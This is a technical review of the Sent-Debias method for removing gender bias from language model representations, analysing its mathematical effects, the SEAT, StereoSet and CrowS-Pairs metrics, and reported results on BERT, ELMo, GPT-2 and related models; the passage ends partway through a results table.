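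*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) treats the debiased model's bias level as an approximate lower bound on its bias after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on biased task data should raise the bias score above that level, so the final score depends on the data as well as the debiasing.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), however, reports that fine-tuning substantially reduced the measured gender information in the hidden states of every encoder tested. The paper suggests that bias may concentrate in the classification layer added for the task. Decisions can still become more biased if the classifier relies more heavily on the gender information that remains. A direct test of relearning would keep applying the subtraction during fine-tuning and check whether the debiased vectors for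 male and female versions of the same sentence move further apart.

### What happens to word predictions

Language models also predict words, and here the effect of the subtraction can be worked out exactly if the output layer is linear. GPT-2 has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. To score a possible next token, it takes the dot product of that token's output vector with the final hidden state $h$. It then converts the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

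$$\log \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = (w_{\text{he}} - w_{\text{she}}) \cdot h$$

The left side is the log-odds of "he" over "she". Replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ changes it by

$$\Delta = -(h \cdot v)\,\bigl((w_{\text{he}} - w_{\text{she}}) \cdot v\bigr)$$

The first factor measures how far the context lies along the gender direction, and the second measures how much the output layer uses that direction to choose between the two words. If either is zero, the subtraction doesn't change the odds.

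Suppose that $h \cdot v$ is 2 and the second factor is 0.5. The subtraction then lowers the log-odds of "he" over "she" by 1, which divides the odds by 2.72. It removes this direction's contribution whatever the other directions contribute, so the result depends on the starting odds. If "he" was 2.72 times as likely as "she", the two words become equally likely. If "he" was 5.5 times as likely because other directions also favoured it, it is still about twice as likely afterwards. If the two words were equally likely, "she" becomes 2.72 times as likely as "he".

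The subtraction also weakens predictions that ought to depend on gender. After "My grandmother said that", a model should give "she" a higher probability than "he". If $h \cdot v$ is −4 here, with negative values on the female side, the subtraction raises the log-odds of "he" by 2. Odds of 20 to 1 in favor of "she" fall to 2.7 to 1, although the original prediction was not a stereotype.

The same formula applies to any two tokens, including ones unrelated to gender. Their odds change whenever their output vectors have different components along $v$. If $v$ captures topic or style as well as gender, removing it will therefore change many predictions that don't involve gender.

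This calculation assumes that the subtraction comes immediately before the linear output layer. BERT has more steps in between. To predict a hidden word, BERT first passes the final hidden state through another layer of weights, a nonlinear function and a normalization step, and only then compares the result with each token's output vector. Writing $T$ for these steps, the change in the log-odds is

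$$\Delta = (w_{\text{he}} - w_{\text{she}}) \cdot \bigl(T(h - (h \cdot v)\,v) - T(h)\bigr)$$

The effect on the odds no longer splits into one factor for the context and one for the two words. It depends on the whole of $h$, so removing the same amount of $v$ can change the odds a lot in one sentence and only slightly, or even in the opposite direction, in another. Finding the effect in a given sentence requires running BERT's prediction head.

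### Is zero the neutral value?

Sent-Debias sets every vector's component along $v$ to zero, which makes sense if zero lies halfway between male and female. A model's training does not guarantee that. PCA does not test for it either, because it uses centred vectors, while the subtraction uses the original ones.

Suppose male sentences lie at about 4 along the gender direction, female sentences at about 2, and sentences without gender at about 3. Setting all these values to zero removes the difference, but it also moves every vector to a place where the model's ordinary vectors never lie.

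The alternative is to subtract only the deviation from the average. If $\mu$ is the average vector over ordinary text, the corrected vector is

$$\hat{h} = h - \bigl((h - \mu) \cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

All the sentences in the example now end up at 3, so the difference between male and female sentences is still gone. LEACE, a later method for removing information from vectors, also corrects around the mean.

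A new classifier trained on the debiased vectors would hardly notice which version the developer chose. The two differ by the same fixed vector for every sentence, and the classifier's constant $b$ can absorb the effect. An output layer that has already been trained can't adjust in this way. With the second factor at 0.5 again, the log-odds of "he" over "she" change as follows:

| Context | Position along $v$ | Set to zero | Set to the average |
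|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |
| No gender | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Female | 2 | −1 | +0.5 |

Setting the component to zero makes "he" less likely relative to "she" in all three contexts, even the one about a woman. Setting it to the average lowers the odds of "he" in the male context, raises them in the female one, and does not change them in the context without gender.

The average of ordinary text may not be neutral either. Trhlik and colleagues reconstructed BERT's training text and found that male terms made up 1.83% of the words and female terms 1.30%, so an average over such text could lean male. The midpoint between the male and female versions of paired sentences would avoid this imbalance, and Sent-Debias already computes the vectors needed to find it.

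How much the displacement matters in a real model depends on the average of $h \cdot v$, which is easy to measure on any sample of text. If that average is far from zero in GPT-2, the linear output layer would pass the displacement directly into the word probabilities. That could help explain why GPT-2 lost far more of its language modelling ability than BERT did in Meade and colleagues' tests. However, those tests don't separate this cause from others, such as the subtracted direction containing more than gender.

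## How is bias scored before and after?

Researchers have scored Sent-Debias mostly with three tests. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) compares the directions of sentence vectors, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use a model's word probabilities to check whether it gives stereotyped sentences higher probability. None of them involves an application, so they are easy to run with and without subtracting the gender subspace. The results are harder to interpret, because a better score can mean that stereotypes are weaker, that the model has become worse at language, or that opposite biases have cancelled out.

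### SEAT

SEAT grew out of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's unconscious associations. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the test to word vectors and reproduced a range of known human biases. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended it to sentences by putting each word into stock phrases such as "This is John" and "John is here". These phrases add little meaning, so the sentence's vector should mostly reflect the inserted word.

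Each test uses two sets of target sentences, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute sentences, $A$ and $B$. In one test, $X$ contains male names, $Y$ female names, $A$ career words and $B$ family words. For a target sentence with vector $w$, the association is its average cosine similarity with the career sentences minus its average with the family sentences:

$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

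Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Write $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ for the average association in each target set, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the associations across both sets together. The effect size is then

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

A positive $d$ means that male names lie closer to career words, relative to family words, than female names do. A negative $d$ means the reverse. When $X$ and $Y$ are the same size, $d$ lies between −2 and 2.

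Suppose "This is John" has an average cosine of 0.50 with the career sentences and 0.44 with the family sentences, so its association is 0.06. Suppose also that the association is 0.02 for "This is Paul", 0.02 for "This is Amy" and −0.02 for "This is Lisa". The male average is 0.04, the female average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so $d$ is 1.22.

That is a large effect for cosines that differ only in the second decimal place. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so $d$ would still be 1.22 if every association shrank to a tenth of its size. A debiasing method that weakens all associations in proportion can therefore leave the SEAT score unchanged.

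The effect in this example is also not statistically significant. SEAT tests significance by regrouping the target sentences and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the original. These four sentences can be split into a "male" pair and a "female" pair in six ways, and two of those splits give a difference that large, so the p-value is 0.33. For this reason, *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. The real tests use many more sentences.

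Six of the tests concern gender. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) sets them out as follows:

| Test | Gendered sentences | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT-6 | Names | Career and family |
| SEAT-6b | Terms such as "man" | Career and family |
| SEAT-7 | Terms | Maths and arts |
| SEAT-7b | Names | Maths and arts |
| SEAT-8 | Terms | Science and arts |
| SEAT-8b | Names | Science and arts |

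In the maths and science tests, the topics are the targets and the gendered sentences are the attributes. The word lists, which *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) reprints, have eight names for each gender and eight words for each topic, such as "salary" for career, "wedding" for family and "NASA" for science. *What Changed?* (2022), a study of debiasing methods, uses career sentences such as "This is an executive".

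Liang et al. and Meade et al. both average the absolute effect sizes across the six tests. This stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also stops random scatter from cancelling. Each group has 64 sentences, made by putting eight names into eight stock phrases. If the sentences were independent, a model with no association would still have an average absolute effect of about 0.14. Because each name appears eight times, they are not independent, and the average is probably higher. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would therefore be weak evidence that bias had fallen.

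Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for models without debiasing. On the test of names with career and family, May and colleagues reported an effect of 0.08 for the large version of BERT without debiasing, using the final hidden state of the special marker. For the base version, also without debiasing, Liang and colleagues reported 0.477 using the pooled output, and Meade and colleagues reported 0.931 using the average over tokens.

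The tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. May and colleagues expected maths versus arts and science versus arts to give similar results, and for simple averages of word vectors they did. But for BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 on the maths test and 0.14 on the science test. For the first GPT model, it was 0.89 on maths and 0.0001 on science. They concluded that SEAT results may not generalise beyond the words and phrases tested, and that cosine similarity may be a poor way to compare these models' sentence representations. Meade and colleagues add that SEAT showed no significant gender effect in GPT-2 even before debiasing, which they take as a reason to doubt the test.

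### StereoSet

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked American crowd workers to write sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. One gender item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotyped answer, "determined" as the anti-stereotyped answer and "fish" as the unrelated answer.

The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped answer a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and 50 counts as unbiased. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful answer a higher probability than the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. This test is fairly easy, since a model can lose a good deal of its ability and still give "determined" a higher probability than "fish".

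StereoSet also has a part in which the model chooses a following sentence, but the studies of Sent-Debias by Meade and colleagues and by Trhlik and colleagues use only the fill-in-the-blank part. The fill-in-the-blank part has 1,026 gender items about 40 target terms, such as "girl". Nadeem and colleagues calculate a score for each term and average the scores. Each term has about 26 items, so one item typically changes its term's score by 3.9 points and the overall score by 0.1. Meade and colleagues used the test split, which has three quarters of the terms, so one item changes their overall score by about 0.13.

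Treating 50 as neutral assumes that the two answers would be equally likely if the model had no stereotypes. This may not be true, because some words are more common than others. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *CrowS-Pairs* and designed a different test.

### CrowS-Pairs

Each pair of sentences in CrowS-Pairs applies the same description to two different groups. In one gender pair, one sentence describes a discovery as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other replaces "female" with "male". The stereotype score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence.

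Nangia and colleagues hide the words that the two sentences share, one at a time, and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct words in each sentence. The sentence with the higher total counts as the more likely one. They never hide the gender word, so its frequency should matter less than if they compared the probabilities of "female" and "male" directly.

Meade and colleagues changed this rule because they worried that such totals might be poorly calibrated. They hide the words that differ and compare their probabilities, such as those of "female" and "male" in the blank. Before debiasing, BERT's scores were almost the same under both rules, at 58.0 with the original and 57.25 with the new one. These correspond to 152 and 150 of the 262 gender pairs, though not necessarily the same pairs.

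The choice of rule may matter more for Sent-Debias. Setting the gender component to zero can shift the odds between male and female words the same way in every context, as in the earlier example with "he" and "she". About 85% of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs express a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, which for gender usually means women. If the gender pairs follow the same pattern, a general shift towards male words would lower the score under Meade and colleagues' rule without weakening any particular stereotype, and a shift towards female words would raise it. StereoSet keeps the gendered word fixed, so a general shift should affect its score less. If the CrowS-Pairs score falls much further than the StereoSet score, that is a reason to check for such a shift.

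Of the 1,508 pairs, 262 concern gender, so each one moves the gender score by 0.38 points. A model choosing at random would score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of trials, so BERT's starting score is just outside the range expected by chance.

Comparing scores before and after debiasing is more precise than this range suggests, because both scores come from the same pairs. A fall of five points is a net change of 13 pairs. If 13 pairs switched to the less stereotyped sentence and none switched back, the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance. If 63 switched one way and 50 the other, chance would be a plausible explanation. The usual tables of scores give only the net change, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

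StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also count only which sentence a model prefers, not how strongly it prefers it. A debiasing method could therefore halve the strength of every preference without changing the score, or change the score a lot by reversing a few very slight ones. Nangia and colleagues also examined the strength of preferences, and noted that in an unbiased model the values should cluster around zero.

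### Averaging the scores

Trhlik and colleagues average the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs stereotype scores into a composite bias score. Their composite performance score averages three other tests:

- BLiMP checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.
- The BabyLM supplement to BLiMP adds five sets of items on dialogue and questions.
- EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world by asking the model to match two contexts with two statements.

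Trhlik and colleagues average the scores mainly because each test covers only part of a model's behaviour. The tests share a scale but use different sentences, so an average should give a fuller picture. The other main reason is that the two bias scores have only a limited correlation, and results for small models are noisy because some of them have learned too few words to display a stereotype. They recommend the composite for general trends and more specialised tests for particular biases.

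Models with higher composite performance also tend to have higher composite bias. The correlation was 0.833 across nine BabyLMs, which are small models trained on little text, and 0.753 across sixteen standard models. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.38 to 0.96 for the BabyLMs and 0.41 to 0.91 for the standard models. The sixteen standard models also aren't independent, since they include three sizes of DialoGPT and two of GPT-2. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a model has to learn what words mean before it can learn stereotypes about them. So when debiasing lowers both scores, damage to the model could explain part of the fall in bias.

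However, because neutral is 50, the middle of the scale, averaging lets deviations in opposite directions cancel out. A model that scores 60 on StereoSet and 40 on CrowS-Pairs gets a composite of 50, which looks perfect. If StereoSet stays at 60 and CrowS-Pairs falls from 48 to 46, the composite improves from 54 to 53 even though the CrowS-Pairs score has moved away from neutral.

The composite can overstate the improvement, as it would for Meade and colleagues' results on religion. After Sent-Debias, GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 62.86 to 35.24, and its StereoSet score fell from 63.26 to 59.62. The composite would fall from 63.1 to 47.4, but the average distance from 50 falls only from 13.1 to 12.2. Meade and colleagues rightly marked the CrowS-Pairs result as slightly worse, because the score ended further from 50 than it started. Averaging the distances from 50 would fix this problem.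 The two calculations agree when both scores stay above 50, as they often do for gender.

Trhlik and colleagues do not say whether their composite covers only gender items. Gender items make up 12% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items and 17% of CrowS-Pairs. If they used the full sets, a five-point fall on the gender pairs would lower the overall CrowS-Pairs score by less than one point, unless debiasing for gender also changed the model's answers about other groups.

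### What a lower score can hide

A model that picks answers at random scores 50 on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Meade and colleagues use this example to show that a method can improve a bias score just by making the model worse. Nadeem and colleagues had anticipated the problem and combined StereoSet's two scores into one, called icat. With $lms$ for the language modelling score and $ss$ for the stereotype score, the formula is

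$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

An ideal model gets an icat score of 100, a random one gets 50, and one that always chooses the stereotype gets 0. The score falls if debiasing damages language modelling, but a better stereotype score can offset that damage. A language modelling score of 90 with a stereotype score of 60 gives an icat of 72, and so does 80 with 55. Meade and colleagues report the two scores separately, which shows how much language modelling worsened as the stereotype score improved.

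The tests can detect bias but can't show that a model has none. May and colleagues make this point about SEAT, and Meade and colleagues make it about all three tests. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) says the same of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One reason is that a test covers only the stereotypes its designers included, and both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs rely on crowd workers in the United States. Another is that opposite associations can cancel out. If one male name has an association of 0.06 with careers and another has −0.06, while the female names are all at zero, SEAT's effect size is zero.

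*The SAME Score* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2024) proposes a measure that avoids the second problem by averaging the size of each word's or sentence's bias, so that opposite biases add up instead of cancelling out. It still covers only the words and sentences that someone chose to test. The existing tests are more useful for showing that debiasing failed than that it worked. If a model still scores most of the stereotyped sentences above their alternatives after debiasing, the method has not worked on those sentences.

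Many of the items are also badly made. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined random samples of 100 items from each dataset and estimated that only 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items and 3% of CrowS-Pairs items were free of the problems they had identified. Even if items with only basic problems, such as spelling mistakes, are accepted, the figures rise to just 10% and 7%. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts "He is Asian and nerdy" with "She is white and outgoing", which changes race, gender and personality together. Another compares women with house burglars. It is hard to say what an unbiased model should prefer in either case.

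These estimates come from small samples and cover all types of bias, so the share among gender items could be different. The original teams checked their data. Nangia and colleagues collected five further opinions on each of their 2,000 pairs and dropped about a quarter of the pairs. In their own comparison, crowd workers accepted 80% of a sample from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of one from StereoSet. Those workers judged whether a stereotype was present, which is a less demanding test than the one Blodgett and colleagues applied.

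When the same items are used before and after debiasing, a flawed item affects the comparison only if its answer changes. But a flip on a meaningless item counts as much as a flip on a good one. Schröder and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the CrowS-Pairs items that used words from fixed lists of group terms and changed one type of bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, still counts the minimal difference between paired sentences as a major strength of CrowS-Pairs, but notes that short, isolated sentences can't capture biases that depend on a longer context.

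Despite these problems, the tests remain in use. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet foundational and uses it to look for the parts of a model that produce stereotypes. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs show limited agreement. Trhlik and colleagues treat them as partial views of the same thing, which is an argument for averaging their scores. If the tests instead measure different things, or mostly noise, the average has no clear meaning. Publishing both scores, along with the number of items that flipped in each direction, would let readers judge for themselves.

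## What did the first experiments on BERT and ELMo show?

In the first experiments, Sent-Debias lowered pretrained BERT's average gender bias score from 0.354 to 0.256. The results were much weaker for ELMo, whose average hardly changed, and for fine-tuned versions of BERT. The version fine-tuned on CoLA, the grammar task, scored worse with debiasing than without it.

Liang and colleagues tested five encoders: BERT-base as Google released it, three copies of it fine-tuned on SST-2 (film reviews), CoLA and QNLI (question answering), and ELMo. They ran the six SEAT gender tests on each, which makes thirty comparisons. Their paper lists all the scores but gives an average only for pretrained BERT. The other averages in this table follow from the listed scores, ignoring plus and minus signs:

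| Encoder | Average before | Average after | Tests closer to zero | Tests that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 0.354 | 0.256 | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| BERT after SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| BERT after CoLA | 0.181 | 0.218 | 2 of 6 | 3 |
| BERT after QNLI | 0.365 | 0.322 | 4 of 6 | 1 |
| ELMo | 0.345 | 0.333 | 4 of 6 | 1 |

Liang and colleagues write that their method reduces bias on most of the tests. That is correct, but the majority is slim, with 18 of the 30 gender scores moving closer to zero. Thirty coin tosses would give 18 or more heads about 18% of the time. Excluding pretrained BERT, 13 of 24 scores moved closer to zero.

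The rise after CoLA is easy to miss in the original paper, but later papers show it. *FairFil* (2021) introduced a competing method that trains a small network to filter gender out of BERT's vectors. Its results table includes the averages for Sent-Debias on all three tasks, and *Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists the same figures.

### Pretrained BERT, test by test

The results for pretrained BERT are the most reliable of the BERT results, because the model's weights are the same before and after. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, report almost identical scores after debiasing, none of them more than 0.007 away from the originals, and add p-values:

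| Test | Before | After | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT-6: names, career and family | +0.477 | −0.096 | 0.69 |
| SEAT-6b: terms, career and family | +0.108 | −0.437 | 0.997 |
| SEAT-7: terms, maths and arts | +0.253 | +0.194 | 0.12 |
| SEAT-7b: names, maths and arts | +0.254 | +0.194 | 0.12 |
| SEAT-8: terms, science and arts | +0.399 | −0.075 | 0.64 |
| SEAT-8b: names, science and arts | +0.636 | +0.540 | 0.002 |

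Three scores fell by about half a point and the other three by less than 0.1. The subtraction nearly eliminated the association of male terms with science but barely affected their association with maths. If it removed gender in general, you would expect similar effects on similar topics.

Yarrabelly and colleagues mark five of the six effects as significant before debiasing and only SEAT-8b as significant afterwards. They conclude that SEAT can't show whether Sent-Debias reduced bias. Losing significance is indeed poor evidence of a reduction, since on the two maths tests the effect had to fall by only 0.06 to lose it. The table also seems to contain some errors. For the paper's own method, it lists an effect of 0.72 with a p-value of 0.63, but a smaller effect in the next column has a p-value of 0.002. The p-values for Sent-Debias are at least consistent with one another.

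### What a change of sign means

Debiasing changed the SEAT-6b score from +0.108 to −0.437. Male terms had been slightly closer to careers, but afterwards female terms were closer, and the association was four times as strong. *Bias at a Second Glance* (2022) similarly reports a substantial bias opposite to the usual stereotype in word vectors trained on German students' peer reviews. The vectors scored −0.748 on the word-level test of names with career and family.

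SEAT's significance test is one-sided, so it detects only the stereotyped association. The p-value of 0.997 means that nearly all random regroupings of the sentences gave a higher score than the actual grouping. This doesn't rule out an association in the reverse direction, and a test for that would give a p-value of about 0.003.

It may seem odd that removing a gender direction can create an association between women and careers. The subtraction probably uncovers one that was already there. Suppose that all the sentence vectors have length one, so that cosines are simply dot products. Write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the average vectors of the male and female sentences, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ for those of the career and family sentences. The top half of the SEAT formula is then

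$$(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b}) = \bigl[(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) \cdot v\bigr]\bigl[(\bar{a} - \bar{b}) \cdot v\bigr] + R$$

The first term is the contribution of the gender direction $v$, and $R$ is the contribution of all the other directions. Sent-Debias deletes the first term. If that term is 0.03 and $R$ is −0.02, the total goes from 0.01 to −0.02, which reverses the association and doubles its size. $R$ also changes a little, because the vectors get shorter and the cosine divides by their length. The method does not push the total towards zero, so the score can end up further from zero when the two terms partly cancelled out before.

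If a developer considers only the familiar stereotypes harmful, the result for pretrained BERT looks better than the published average suggests, because the average with signs included fell from 0.354 to 0.053. A developer who wants gender to make no difference should care about bias in both directions, so the published average of 0.256 is more relevant.

### Did the method just learn its own word list?

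Some of SEAT's gendered words also appear in the ten pairs that Liang and colleagues used to estimate the gender direction. According to the word lists in *It's All in the Name* (2019), twelve of the maths test's sixteen gender terms are in those pairs. The lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give imply that eight of the science test's sixteen terms are too. Of the sixteen names, only "John" is in the pairs.

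If the method neutralised only its own words, it should therefore do better on the tests that use terms than on those that use names. For pretrained BERT, it did better on names. The average over the three tests with names fell from 0.456 to 0.277, while the average over the three with terms fell only from 0.253 to 0.235. This is some evidence that the method's effect extends beyond its own words, although the rise on SEAT-6b accounts for most of the weak result on terms.

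This comparison is possible because May and colleagues made two versions of each test, one with names and one with terms. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that the original word-level tests used names for careers but terms for maths and science, so a difference between those tests could come from either the topic or the type of word.

### BERT after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning alone changed BERT's scores a great deal. After fine-tuning on CoLA, the ordinary model's average was 0.181, lower than the 0.256 that Sent-Debias achieved on pretrained BERT. After QNLI, the average stayed about the same, but all six scores became negative, meaning that on this measure the model associated women more than men with careers, maths and science. Liang and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning often lowers the scores, but they rightly rejected it as a debiasing method because its effects are inconsistent.

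Some individual scores changed greatly after debiasing. On the QNLI model, the association of male terms with science went from −0.087 to +0.716, so a strong stereotype appeared where there had been almost no association. On the SST-2 model, the association of male names with maths went from +1.153 to −0.755. Because the average ignores signs, this reversal counts as an improvement of 0.398 and makes up 84% of the fall in that model's total.

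The subtraction may not have caused these changes, because the scores before and after debiasing probably come from separate training runs. *sent debias*, the readme for the code by Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), supports this by describing a download with separate "biased" and "debiased" models for each task.

SEAT scores can vary a lot between training runs. *MABEL* reports results from three runs of its own debiasing method, which trains BERT further on pairs of sentences. The standard deviation was 0.488 on one test and 0.090 for the average over all six. If fine-tuning on a task is about as variable, the difference in average score between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. Liang and colleagues found smaller changes than that after fine-tuning: falls of 0.079 and 0.043 and a rise of 0.038.

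An experiment by Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues shows how easily these averages change. Their method replaces gendered words in the training sentences during fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained a version that replaced a random 5% of the tokens, which has little to do with gender. Even so, the average for QNLI fell from 0.365 in the ordinary model to 0.178, and the average for CoLA rose from 0.181 to 0.343. Both differences are several times larger than those between Liang and colleagues' models.

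The CoLA model also had little room to improve. Its average started at 0.181, not far above the roughly 0.14 that random scatter alone would produce, so the rise to 0.218 is weak evidence that Sent-Debias made the model more biased. The falls for SST-2 and QNLI are likewise weak evidence that it made those models less biased. Repeating each fine-tuning run several times would show whether any of the three changes is real.

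### ELMo

Liang and colleagues did not fine-tune ELMo, so variation between training runs can't explain its results. Like the QNLI model, ELMo began with mostly negative scores. The largest change was on the test of names with career and family, where the score went from −0.380 to −0.298. May and colleagues had also measured −0.38 for ELMo on that test. Scores on two other tests moved slightly further from zero, and the one change of sign, from +0.016 to −0.013, is too small to mean anything.

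Small changes suggest that the term for the gender direction in the formula above was already close to zero. Career and family sentences may have hardly differed along that direction, in which case the associations lay elsewhere in ELMo's vectors. Or the male and female test sentences may have hardly differed along it, which would mean that the estimated direction was a poor measure of gender. Comparing "This is a man" with "This is a woman" along the direction would help to tell these explanations apart, but the paper doesn't include this check.

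### Comparison with debiasing single words

Liang and colleagues compared their result for pretrained BERT with three alternatives:

| Method | Average absolute effect |
|---|---|
| BERT without debiasing | 0.354 |
| Average of debiased FastText word vectors | 0.565 |
| Average of debiased BERT word vectors | 0.861 |
| BERT debiased with stock phrases | 0.298 |
| BERT debiased with natural sentences (Sent-Debias) | 0.256 |

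FastText is a set of fixed word vectors. For the two word-level alternatives, Liang and colleagues debiased each word's vector as Hard-Debias does, then averaged the vectors in a sentence. Both scored worse than BERT without debiasing, and the paper concludes that debiasing words is not enough. *FairFil* draws the same conclusion, but it repeats the same numbers, so it isn't independent support.

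The comparison doesn't include a SEAT score before debiasing for either word-level method. Averaged word vectors can start with much larger SEAT effects than BERT. On the test of names with career and family, May and colleagues measured 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors, another set of fixed word vectors, and 0.08 for the large version of BERT. If averaged FastText vectors start anywhere near 1.74, then 0.565 could be a big improvement. The table supports choosing Sent-Debias over these two alternatives to get a low SEAT score, but it doesn't show that word-level debiasing failed.

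Liang and colleagues also plotted average vectors for several words in two dimensions. Before debiasing, "science" and "technology" were closer to "man", and "literature" and "art" were closer to "woman". Afterwards, these words were more evenly placed between the two. They made the plot with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort longer distances, so the plot adds little to the evidence from the scores.

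### Errors in the paper, and the religion test

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its table. According to the text, the score on test C7 (SEAT-7) fell from +0.542 to −0.033 after fine-tuning on SST-2 and to +0.288 after CoLA. The table gives +0.253 for pretrained BERT, −0.219 after SST-2 and +0.268 after CoLA, and its figures for SEAT-7b don't match the text either. The text may come from an earlier set of experiments. It uses these numbers to show that fine-tuning lowers bias, but in the table the CoLA score is slightly higher than the original. The table is more reliable, since *FairFil* and *MABEL* both repeat its values and Yarrabelly and colleagues got results close to its debiased values.

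For religion, Liang and colleagues used a different measure, MAC, which averages the cosine distances between religious terms and stereotyped words. It runs from 0 to 2, and they treat 1 as unbiased. Debiasing moved the score closer to 1 in all three models tested: from 0.035 to 0.379 for pretrained BERT, from 1.200 to 1.000 for BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, and from 0.243 to 0.757 for BERT fine-tuned on CoLA. They cite the rise from 0.035 to 1.200 after fine-tuning on SST-2 as a sign that fine-tuning can amplify bias, but by their standard it is an improvement, because 1.200 is much closer to 1.

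### The warnings in the paper

Like May and colleagues, Liang and colleagues write that a good score doesn't prove the absence of bias, and debiasing did not remove all the bias they measured. They tested their models under only one definition of bias, and they warn that further fine-tuning on biased data could bring bias back or amplify it. They also ask developers to look for bias in each application instead of relying on a debiased encoder.

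A year earlier, May and colleagues had strongly cautioned against treating either the number of significant SEAT effects or their average size as an absolute measure of bias. The fall from 0.354 to 0.256 is in a very similar average. It shows that the subtraction weakened most of the associations in these six tests on pretrained BERT, but not that it removed 28% of the model's gender bias.

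## Do bias scores fall in other model architectures?

When researchers ran Sent-Debias on GPT-2, two LLaMA models and several relatives of BERT, most gender bias scores moved closer to neutral. Many of the improvements were small, however, and a model that improves a lot on one test may barely change on another. The evidence that Sent-Debias reduces racial bias is much weaker. In one set of experiments on four models, the race scores got worse as often as they got better.

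### Three BERT-style models

Trhlik and colleagues applied Sent-Debias to BERT and to two BabyLMs, LTG-BERT and LTG-Baseline. LTG-BERT keeps BERT's basic design but adds normalization steps and encodes word positions differently. During training it hides runs of neighbouring tokens instead of scattered ones. Its developers trained it for 1,500 passes through about 100 million words, including subtitles, Wikipedia and speech to children. LTG-Baseline has the same design but made only 20 passes through its training text.

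Subtracting the gender direction lowered the composite bias score (the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores) in all three models. This is a useful check because the models were trained on different text. In the BabyLM text, male terms are about twice as common as female terms (2.07% of words against 1.03%), a wider gap than in BERT's training text.

The result may not concern gender alone. Trhlik and colleagues call it a fall in "composite gender bias", but they also use the composite to judge methods aimed at race, and report, for instance, that the race version of INLP did not reduce it. This would make little sense if the composite contained only gender items, so it probably covers every type of bias in the two datasets.

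Trhlik and colleagues also used canonical correlation to measure how similarly the models responded to all the debiasing methods tested. This method finds the weighted combination of bias and performance changes that agrees best between two models. The correlation was 0.981 for BERT and LTG-Baseline and 0.796 for BERT and LTG-BERT. The 0.796 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the paper describes only about eight interventions and the procedure chooses the best-matching weights. Eight pairs of unrelated random changes would typically give about 0.7. The 0.981 is well above that, but it describes the methods as a group, so BERT and LTG-Baseline could still differ on Sent-Debias.

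### Four models and three tests

Meade and colleagues published much more detailed results for the small or base versions of four models. Besides BERT and GPT-2, they tested ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT that reuses one set of weights in every layer, and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but trained for longer on more text. The composites in this table follow from their StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores for gender:

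| Model | SEAT average | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 → 0.434 | 60.28 → 59.37 | 57.25 → 52.29 | 58.8 → 55.8 |
| ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.352 | 59.93 → 58.38 | 48.09 → 47.33 | 54.0 → 52.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.940 → 0.846 | 66.32 → 62.77 | 60.15 → 52.11 | 63.2 → 57.4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.251 | 62.65 → 56.05 | 56.87 → 56.11 | 59.8 → 56.1 |

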